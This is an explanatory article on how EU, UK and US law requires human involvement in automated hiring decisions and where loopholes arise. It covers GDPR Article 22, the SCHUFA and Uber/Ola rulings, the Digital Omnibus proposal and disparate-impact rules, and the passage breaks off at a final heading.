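# Legal requirements for human involvement in automated hiring decisions and their loopholes

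## How automated screening works and where the law places a human

Automated screening is the use of software to reject, score, rank or shortlist job applicants. Employers use it mainly because one online vacancy can draw far more applications than a recruiter has time to read. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States often give a human some part in the decision. Some apply only when no human takes part. Others require the employer to have someone oversee the system, or entitle a rejected applicant to have a person review the decision. The laws differ on what counts as taking part, which leaves loopholes. An employer can sometimes arrange the human's part so that a law no longer applies, even though the software's output still determines most of the results.

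Automated screening is common but far from universal. SHRM, the US professional association for human resources (HR), surveyed 1,908 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and reported that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, more than in any other HR function. This figure is an imperfect measure of automated screening because it includes employers who use AI only to write job advertisements or schedule interviews, and it probably misses many who reject applicants by simple fixed rules that few people would call AI.

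It is much less clear how often software rejects people before anybody reads their application. In a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said AI screens out some candidates by rules that humans set, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Another résumé company, MyPerfectResume, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) puts the share who reported automatic rejection before human review at 65%. Both companies benefit when job seekers are worried, and neither figure is strong evidence.

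### From application form to offer

Larger employers usually run hiring through an applicant tracking system, a database that stores each application, moves it from stage to stage and emails applicants. Products vary, but a typical vacancy goes through eight steps.

Automated screening begins with the application form. Before anyone applies, a person decides what the job requires and which questions to ask. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found that at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, one analyst per vacancy turned the employer's wishes into search filters and keywords, and that the agency kept no record of how the analyst chose them.

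Knockout questions come next. These application questions, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country, trigger a fixed rule that rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. Workday's *Steps*, part of the administrator guide to its widely used hiring system, describes how the employer writes condition rules and the software checks them in order. The software applies the first rule a candidate meets, which moves them to a later stage or rejects them, and ignores the rest. Employers can attach such rules to the application or to any later stage, for instance to decline everyone who fails a background check. Gem's *Knockout questions* describes an option to schedule the rejection email, so an applicant cannot safely infer from a delay that somebody read the form.

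A person writes the knockout rule, so a careers page from the College of Wooster holds the recruiter, rather than the software, responsible for the rejection. Whether a person acts again when an applicant fails the question depends on the product. Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions* describes rejection "without any manual review". Software from JOIN, a rival vendor, flags the failed answer and logs the matching rule, but a recruiter must still carry out the rejection. Two applicants who give the same wrong answer can therefore have different legal positions because only one employer's software requires a recruiter to act. Laws also differ on whether a fixed rule like this counts as automated decision-making.

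A keyword filter compares the words in a résumé with those in the job description. *Better Together* (2025) describes a conventional arrangement in which recruiters see a keyword-based match score beside each application and decide for themselves how to use it when shortlisting. An employer can also set a score below which the system rejects applications, though this seems to be less common than many applicants believe. The vendor Mokaru gives a second-hand account of interviews that the résumé company Enhancv held with a very small sample of 25 US recruiters. Of these, 23 said their systems did not reject applications based on a résumé's content or format, and two had turned on a rejection threshold. All 25 used knockout questions where a role had them.

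Newer systems replace or supplement the keyword count with a model score. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, set out how this works. The software first parses the résumé, which means that it extracts items such as jobs, dates and skills from free text. It then converts the résumé and the job description into vectors, long lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A common score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors *a* and *b*:

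score = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The smaller the angle between the vectors, the closer the score is to 1. A résumé that mentions "leading a team" can score well against an advertisement for "staff management", a match that a keyword filter would miss. Some systems instead have a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, recommend candidates directly. People can choose the criteria and the cut-off, but nobody assesses individual applicants at this step. The employer may not even know how the ranking works. Galdón-Clavell reports that Barcelona Activa had no access to the matching logic of the platform it used.

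The recruiter then receives a list with the best matches at the top. This is often the first time a person can read an individual application. According to *Better Together*, the number of applicants a recruiter shortlists depends on the number of interview places. A recruiter with few places to fill therefore has little reason to read to the bottom of the list. In Barcelona, the analysts could not see every candidate because the platform returned only the profiles that matched the search, and the agency kept no record of whom the search had left out.

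Once a recruiter has enough candidates, they can reject the rest in bulk by selecting the remaining applications, marking them as rejected and sending one standard email. A person does this, and the system can record that person's name against every rejection, including those of applicants whose files nobody opened.

The interview and the offer leave the most room for human judgement. A hiring manager, often from the team with the vacancy, questions the remaining candidates and picks one. In *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), recruiters said that AI also drafted their interview questions and scoring sheets and summarised candidates' answers for the hiring manager. One added that people very rarely went back to the transcript.

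### An invented vacancy

The employer in this example is invented, and so are all its numbers. It advertises one job and receives 1,000 applications.

| Step | Applicants | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | 1,000 apply | Sets the requirements in advance |
| Knockout questions | 300 rejected | Wrote the rule; opens no application |
| Model score | 700 scored and ranked | Chose the criteria; opens no application |
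| Recruiter's list | Top 50 opened | Reads 50 applications |
| Bulk rejection | 650 rejected | Selects them all and confirms once |
| Interview and offer | Some of the 50 | Interviews and chooses |

The employer rejects 950 of the 1,000 applicants without anyone opening their applications. Its records list 300 of these as automatic rejections and 650 as rejections by a recruiter, although the recruiter knew no more about the 650 applicants than about the 300.

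The recruiter is also better placed to catch scores that are too high than scores that are too low. A careful reader of the top 50 files can notice that a candidate is weaker than the score suggests and correct the mistake. But if the model wrongly ranks a strong candidate 400th, the recruiter never reaches that file. Reading the top 50 with more skill or care would not help that candidate, because the recruiter would have to change which files to open.

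### Scope test, oversight and review on request

Laws use human involvement for three purposes. The first is as part of a scope test, which determines which tools or decisions a law covers. For example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision is solely automated unless a person is involved in a way that counts in law. If a person is, the decision falls outside the article and the applicant loses its protections.

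An oversight rule requires the employer to keep a person involved for as long as the system runs, and doing so does not exempt the employer from the law. The EU's AI Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses, and Punzi and colleagues include human oversight among the safeguards the Act requires for such systems. Under the Act, human oversight means designing and staffing a system so that people can understand, monitor and override it.

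Under review on request, a person at the employer looks at a case only after the applicant learns of the rejection and objects. How much this helps depends on how many applicants know that software played a part and ask for review. If 10 of the 950 rejected applicants in the invented example asked, 940 rejections would stand without anyone having read the applications.

The three cases give employers different incentives. Review on request takes the employer time for each applicant who asks, and oversight takes time for as long as the system is in use. Under a scope test, adding a person can save the employer money, because it may remove duties to notify, explain or hear appeals. If reading an application properly takes five minutes, reading the 650 lower-ranked applications would take about 54 hours, while rejecting them in bulk takes a few seconds. If the law accepts any human action as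 involvement, both methods bring the same legal benefit, and an employer who wants only that benefit has no reason to read the applications.

Many employers add a recruiter because they want the recruiter's judgement. But a scope test of this kind gives employers a reason to include a person, and gives them a reason to ensure that person reads carefully only if the law also specifies what the person must do.

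### Nominal review and automation bias

Nominal review is human sign-off that is recorded but involves no real examination of the case, as in the bulk rejection of the 650. Meaningful human review is done by a person with the authority, information, training and time to change the result. Laws differ in how they distinguish the two, and some barely do.

Recruiters whose review is only nominal may sincerely believe they are in control. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025, and most felt firmly in control of their hiring decisions, but their descriptions of the work often suggested otherwise. One recruiter used an AI filter for first screening and saw no need to double-check whom it removed. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of candidates, and she moved those candidates to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in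 control because the responsibility was hers and the agent did only what she told it to do. A recruiter could therefore honestly tell a court or regulator "I decide" while leaving the filter's work unchecked. The researchers recruited people who already used generative AI in hiring, so the interviews cannot show how common such habits are.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Unlike nominal review, it can affect a reviewer who opens the file and reads it. A recruiter who sees a score of 38 out of 100 beside a good résumé may start looking for a flaw that explains the score. An employer can fix nominal review by allowing more time and requiring the recruiter to open each file. Experiments on reviewers can test whether these changes also fix automation bias.

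### Disparate impact

A separate body of law applies to the results of hiring, whether a person or software produced them. Disparate impact occurs when a selection practice disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient job-related reason, even if the employer didn't intend it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal job discrimination law, applies this idea to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires.

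The usual numerical benchmark comes from federal guidelines of 1978. In the codified text, EEOC (2024) treats a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose that the 700 scored applicants in the invented example were 400 men and 300 women, and that the recruiter opened the files of 32 men and 18 women:

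(18 ÷ 300) ÷ (32 ÷ 400) = 6% ÷ 8% = 0.75, which is below 0.80.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The gap in the example may be too uncertain to count. A chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain a difference, gives a probability of about 0.3 for a gap at least this large if selection were unrelated to sex. If the same rates held across ten such vacancies, the probability would drop to about 0.001. A single vacancy will therefore seldom provide enough data, and an applicant needs records that usually only the employer or the vendor holds.

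The federal government has turned against this approach. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race to even out their results. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The official agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Galdón-Clavell also used the ratio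 in Barcelona, where EU and Spanish law set no such threshold, and found that women's shortlisting rate for mid-salary jobs was 0.786 of the reference group's, although men and women did about equally well overall.

The guidelines cover any selection procedure, so an employer cannot escape them by adding a recruiter, though it might escape a scope test that way. Adding a recruiter can still make a claim harder to prove, because the Justice Department's opinion would require the applicant to show which specific practice caused the unequal result. That is fairly easy in the invented example, where the recruiter opened the 50 files with the highest scores. If the recruiter had picked 50 files from various parts of the list and kept no notes, nobody could say with confidence how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the recruiter.

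## Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation in the EU that handles personal data, including any employer that collects job applications. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A rejection that falls within the article is lawful only on one of three grounds, and the applicant can usually ask for a human review. A rejection that is not based "solely" on automated processing needs none of those grounds, though the rest of the GDPR still applies to it.

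### What counts as a solely automated decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency in the case. The Court said the article applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

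Job applicants should have little difficulty showing a significant effect. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, alongside the automatic refusal of online credit. Recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, guide courts but are not binding on their own.

The CJEU also concluded that "decision" covers many kinds of act, since under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". A rejection before the final choice of whom to hire can therefore qualify too.

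Human involvement is harder to assess. If Article 22 is read literally, a single click by a recruiter means that the processing was not solely automated. The article would then not apply to the 650 applicants whom the recruiter in the hypothetical vacancy rejected in bulk.

European regulators rejected that reading before the GDPR took effect. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251, in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the group that May, endorsed them. Under WP251, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's result without any actual influence on it. Human review must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs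 the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people take part, and at what stage, when it assesses the risks of its system.

The bulk rejection fails this test because the recruiter considered nothing about the 650 applicants beyond their place on a list, despite having the authority, and probably the competence, to reinstate any of them. A quick skim of each file is harder to classify. At ten seconds per file, the recruiter would finish in less than two hours, and the log would record that a person had viewed every one. WP251 sets no minimum reading time and no rate at which a reviewer should disagree with the software. Its criteria also do not rule out automation bias, since a reviewer with full authority and all the data may still follow the score. The guidelines do not bind courts, and Dutch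 judges have since ruled on whether the review of decisions about Uber and Ola drivers was merely symbolic.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Consent is a weak basis in hiring. The GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant who must tick a box to be considered for a job has little freedom to refuse. Employers have a better argument under the contract exception, because screening applicants is a step towards an employment contract. WP251 gives the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and finds it cannot practically identify suitable candidates without first using software to sift out irrelevant ones. The guidelines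 accept that automated decisions may then be necessary to draw up a shortlist.

The example doesn't specify how many applications are too many. At five minutes each, 20,000 applications would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one recruiter. The 700 that the software scored in the invented vacancy would take about 58 hours. An employer can plausibly say it is unable to read 20,000 applications, but the employer with 700 has decided that reading them isn't worth the money. The exception also gives employers a reason to make applying easier, because they will probably receive more applications, which strengthens their case for having no person read them.

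An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least allow the applicant to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Human review under this rule happens on request, and WP251 says the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant supplies. Where national law authorises the decision, that law must lay down suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held in SCHUFA that these must include the same three rights.

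A solely automated decision also may not be based on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards. Résumés often contain sensitive data. For example, an applicant may explain a gap in employment by an illness or list a post in a union. An employer that relies on the contract exception must therefore ensure that its model does not use such details, which is difficult if the model scores the whole text of a résumé.

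### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 applies only when an applicant invokes it. The article is worded as a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. An employer could therefore argue that it may reject people automatically until one of them complains. The competing view is that the article prohibits such decisions even if nobody complains, unless an exception applies.

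The structure of Article 22 supports reading it as a prohibition. If automated decisions were lawful until somebody objected, an employer would hardly need to obtain explicit consent beforehand. The right to human intervention would also add little, because an applicant could already avoid the automated decision by objecting. WP251 adopted this reading, and the CJEU confirmed it in SCHUFA, calling the article a "prohibition in principle" and saying that a breach does not depend on the individual invoking it.

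Because Article 22 is a prohibition, every unjustified automatic rejection of a job applicant is unlawful, and a regulator can act even if no applicant has come forward. A right to object, like review on request, would help only the few applicants who found out that the decision was automated and complained. The United Kingdom inherited the article when it left the EU but has since replaced it with a more permissive rule.

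### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses scores predicting how people will behave, for instance whether they will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

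OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

The argument against applying Article 22 was that a score is only a preparatory step. SCHUFA did not lend money, so any decision was the bank's, and the bank could say that a loan officer had taken part. The Wiesbaden court objected that SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

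The CJEU considered the three conditions in turn. It found that a decision can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as automated in its question. To assess the score's effect, the CJEU relied on that court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" if the score was insufficient. It concluded that a credit agency makes a solely automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

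The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's act could be a decision, organisations might circumvent Article 22, and people in OQ's position would have nobody who could give them an explanation. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman writes that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

The Court treated SCHUFA's automated production of the score as the decision, before any person had considered the case. It did not ask whether a loan officer's later review was meaningful. Adding a human reviewer after the score is produced does not automatically take the score outside Article 22. The reviewer's conduct still matters, but as evidence of how strongly the lender relies on the score.

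Critics, including Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision when one client uses it and mere information when another does, and the company that produces it may not know which. The judgment also sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Reliance in "almost all cases" was enough, but it is unclear whether 80% or 60% would be.

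The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German statute authorised the practice. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts that it did, because the statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### From credit scores to candidate scores

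SCHUFA concerns credit, as does Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU's later ruling on explanations. The Dutch rulings on Uber and Ola concern people already at work. A rejected job applicant who relies on these cases has to argue by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on who produces the score.

The closest match to SCHUFA in hiring is a vendor that gathers its own data about candidates, rates them for its own purposes and sells the ratings to employers. Like SCHUFA, such a vendor is a controller under the GDPR, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. If employers nearly always reject candidates with low ratings, the vendor's rating looks very much like SCHUFA's score.

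In the invented vacancy, the recruiter relied strongly on the ranking, rejecting every applicant below 50th. The careful interviews its staff gave some of the top 50 do not help the employer, because the CJEU based its finding on what happened to people with insufficient scores and did not require that a good score guarantee a loan.

The employer could argue, though not very convincingly, that the rejection resulted from its choice to read only 50 files. A bank may treat a given credit score as too low whoever else applies, whereas a candidate ranked 400th for this vacancy might have reached the top 50 in a weaker field. But the software still determined which applicants were rejected without having their applications read, even though the employer chose how many.

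Many hiring vendors would say that they are processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, because they run the software on the employer's instructions and for the employer's purposes. On that view, the employer is the controller of both the score and the rejection, just as if it had built the software itself. SCHUFA applies less clearly to this arrangement because no independent third party receives the score. The CJEU tied its concern about a gap in protection to situations with three parties, and an employer that controls the scoring should be able to obtain the information needed to explain it. The employer could therefore argue that its score is only preparatory and that a court should look at the recruiter's later decision instead.

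The broader reading still seems better. The CJEU classified the score as a decision before it considered the gap in protection, and Article 22 does not distinguish between scores based on who calculates them. If in-house scores were exempt, an employer could avoid the ruling by moving scoring from an outside agency to its own HR department, leaving applicants no better protected than before. But SCHUFA did not settle the point, and an employer can reasonably contest it.

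For the 650 applicants, the dispute may not matter much. Their rejections received only nominal human review, so they were solely automated under WP251 even if the score itself was not a decision. The dispute matters when a recruiter reads every file properly but almost always agrees with the software. That would probably count as meaningful human review under WP251, but under SCHUFA the score could still be the decision if the recruiter drew strongly on it.

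A high rate of agreement, such as 95%, would not prove that recruiters relied on the score, because a careful recruiter may independently reach the same result as a good model. To check for reliance, an employer could have some recruiters assess a sample of applications before seeing any scores, then compare their results with those of recruiters who see the scores first. Neither WP251 nor the judgment requires such a test.

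### The explanation an applicant can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to an automated decision under Article 22 the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ wanted to use this right against SCHUFA, but the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the ruling did not determine how much information it covers. The Court took up that question in CJEU (2025), its judgment on the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

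An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to a summary by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but it remained unclear what the company had to hand over.

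The CJEU required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted from the judgment by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Providing a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

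In hiring, such an explanation might tell the candidate who came 400th that the model found no evidence in the résumé of managing staff, and that such evidence would have added ten points. Because the employer used a ranking, the candidate would also need to know whether ten more points would have put them in the top 50. Some employers could not explain this without their vendor's help, including Barcelona Activa, which had no access to its platform's matching logic.

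A vendor can no longer refuse to explain its method just by calling it a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA had refused to disclose its factors and weights.

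The greater obstacle for applicants is that employers have a clear duty to explain the logic of a decision only when Article 22 covers it. An employer can therefore refuse to explain a decision by saying that a recruiter made it. To prove otherwise, the applicant needs to know how the recruiter used the scores, but the employer holds those records. A regulator has the power to demand them. Logs showing how many low-scored files recruiters opened, and how many of those candidates they advanced, would be far better evidence than a written policy that a human always decides.

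### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU data law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists it as COM(2025) 837. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must agree on the changes before they become law. A separate part of the package, which delays duties under the AI Act, has moved faster.

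The Council's position on Article 22 has changed more than once. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, reproduces the Commission's rewrite of the article but deletes it. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, confirms the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 21 May a rewrite was back in a different form, according to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

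| Version | Basic rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force | Right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Decision must be necessary for the contract |
| Commission, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions allowed only on the three existing grounds | Decision can be necessary even if a person could have made it |
| Council draft, February 2026 | No change to the law in force | No change to the law in force |
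| Council draft, May 2026 | Rewritten article, with "right not to be subject" restored | Clarification about human alternatives moved to recital 38 |

The Commission's new basic rule attracted criticism because it drops the word "right" and begins with what organisations may do. EDRi (2026) objected that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Logically, the change is small, since a decision allowed "only where" one of three grounds applies is still forbidden in all other cases. But the CJEU has already ruled on the existing wording, and new wording would give companies a reason to contest the article's meaning again. Barczentewicz, who favours looser data rules, also reads the Council's return to the old wording as preserving the prohibition that the Court endorsed.

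The change to the contract exception would matter more to job applicants. Under the present text, an applicant can argue that automatic rejection was unnecessary because the employer could have had people read the applications. The Commission's proposal would remove that argument. Under its version of recital 38, organisations should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, so software would be compared only with other software. In the invented vacancy, it would no longer count against the employer that people could have read the applications in 58 hours.

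There is a reasonable case for some clarification. A person could make almost any decision that software makes, given enough time. If that possibility always ruled out the contract exception, the exception would never apply, even to the employer with tens of thousands of applications. But the Commission's wording covers far more than that employer, because it sets no threshold for the number of applications or the cost of reading them. By May the Council had moved the clarification into a recital, where it would guide courts without binding them. Barczentewicz adds that the May draft tasks the EDPB with specifying criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. The EDPB could then settle questions that WP251 left open, such as how much time a reviewer needs.

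Another part of the proposal could make it harder to find out how an employer made its decision. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A rejected applicant may well want the information for a discrimination claim, and an employer could argue that this is such a purpose. The Council's February draft instead required the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data protection rights.

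The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Parliament has been slower. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). That report is only a starting point. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking*, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart in early October.

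Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that the Parliament still had no position on 25 October. Rudl expects one in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. EU heads of government had called for agreement by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), so the proposal is set to miss that date. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 remains in force, and employers must still follow it as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

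## The Uber and Ola driver cases and the EU Platform Work Directive

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It had to consider how a company can prove that a person, rather than software, took a decision, a question the CJEU did not settle in SCHUFA. The drivers who sued had already worked through the apps, so none of the lawsuits concerned hiring. But Uber argued, much as an employer accused of automatically rejecting applicants would, that software had only flagged cases and that trained staff had decided them.

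### The decisions that drivers challenged

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes the claimants as a group of London drivers supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). The drivers relied on the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions.

The case closest to hiring concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told them the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that drivers in another case asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. Ola's drivers sought similar information about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and how journeys were allocated.

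The Court of Appeal held that the companies made automated decisions when they assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers and scored them for fraud, and when Uber closed accounts. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court had dismissed one claim in March 2021 because it thought the software influenced drivers too little to affect them significantly. Of the decisions the Court of Appeal considered automated, assigning rides most resembles ranking job applicants, since software chooses who gets an opportunity. The comparison is loose, because a driver who misses one ride can expect another offer soon.

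### Why the court found Uber's review symbolic

Uber said that its fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules and sent suspicious cases to an operational risk team. According to WageIndicator, the team is in Kraków. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. The District Court accepted this explanation and concluded that people had been meaningfully involved.

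The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the staff had done what the protocols described. It found that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the decisions on three of the four drivers, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted those three or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for other drivers whose accounts the team had closed or restored because of a conversation with them after a temporary block.

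Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber's message to this driver had also described the alleged conduct, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics. The court therefore rejected the fourth driver's claims that the decision was solely automated and that Uber had wrongly refused to explain the logic behind it.

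The drivers also failed to widen the right to an explanation. The court held that Article 15 guarantees information about the logic behind a decision only if the decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Metikoš argues that the wording also allows a broader reading, and points out that Austria's data protection authority ordered an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. He prefers the Austrian approach because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes.

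The court rejected the companies' main argument against disclosure, that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. It ruled that they could protect their secrets without withholding everything. They had to state which factors the software considered and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons.

Uber maintained that people had reviewed the closures. It told TaxiPoint that the rulings concerned only a few UK drivers and very specific circumstances between 2018 and 2020.

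### Evidence that a person decided

Uber described the same software, team and protocols for all four drivers, but the court accepted that a person had made the decision in only one case, that of the driver Uber had interviewed. Neither a written procedure nor a rule that two people must agree persuaded the court. Turner (2023), a barrister's note on the judgments, also treats the rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" as a finding on the facts. A company with better records might therefore succeed with the same procedure.

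An employer that relies on its recruitment policy, or on a log with a recruiter's name beside each rejection, offers roughly the same evidence as Uber did. It could also keep figures on low-scored candidates whom recruiters advanced and notes on what a recruiter learned from each application. In the invented vacancy, the employer has neither for the 650 applicants it rejected in bulk.

Evidence that a recruiter reviewed some applications may not protect the employer against claims from other applicants, because the Amsterdam court reached separate conclusions about individual drivers. Suppose the recruiter had opened 60 of those 650 files and moved five candidates to interview. The employer could then give a court the kind of figure that Uber lacked, but the five interviews might not help it against any of the 590 applicants whose files remained unopened.

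Courts probably won't require an interview before every rejection. Uber's drivers had no chance to answer the accusation against them, whereas a recruiter who reads a job application carefully has already considered the applicant's own account. An interview is also imperfect evidence of human involvement, because the interviewer may have decided beforehand to follow the software. The court accepted that a person had intervened, but did not measure how much the interview affected the result.

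The Amsterdam court expected Uber, which held the records, to substantiate its account of what its staff had done. The drivers did not have to prove that the staff had done nothing. This reasoning helps job applicants, who rarely have records of what a recruiter did, although Dutch appeal rulings do not bind courts in other countries.

### Penalties against Uber

The drivers did not immediately get the explanation they had won the right to. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The penalties were growing by €4,000 a day. The union says Uber had supplied only more information about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already found to be symbolic. An employer in the same position would have to explain how the software scored the applicant, not just describe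 what its recruiters did.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a complaint that CNIL, the French regulator, received in 2020 from a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

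The finding on temporary deactivations could matter in hiring because a company may be liable for an automatic step even if its staff can reverse it later. If an employer's software rejects applicants immediately, a recruiter's later check may not cure the original decision.

Litigation over Uber's other systems continues. The foundation Stichting WIE International has brought a collective action alleging that Uber breaches the GDPR by using automated decisions to set pay and allocate rides.

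### Systems that "take or support" decisions

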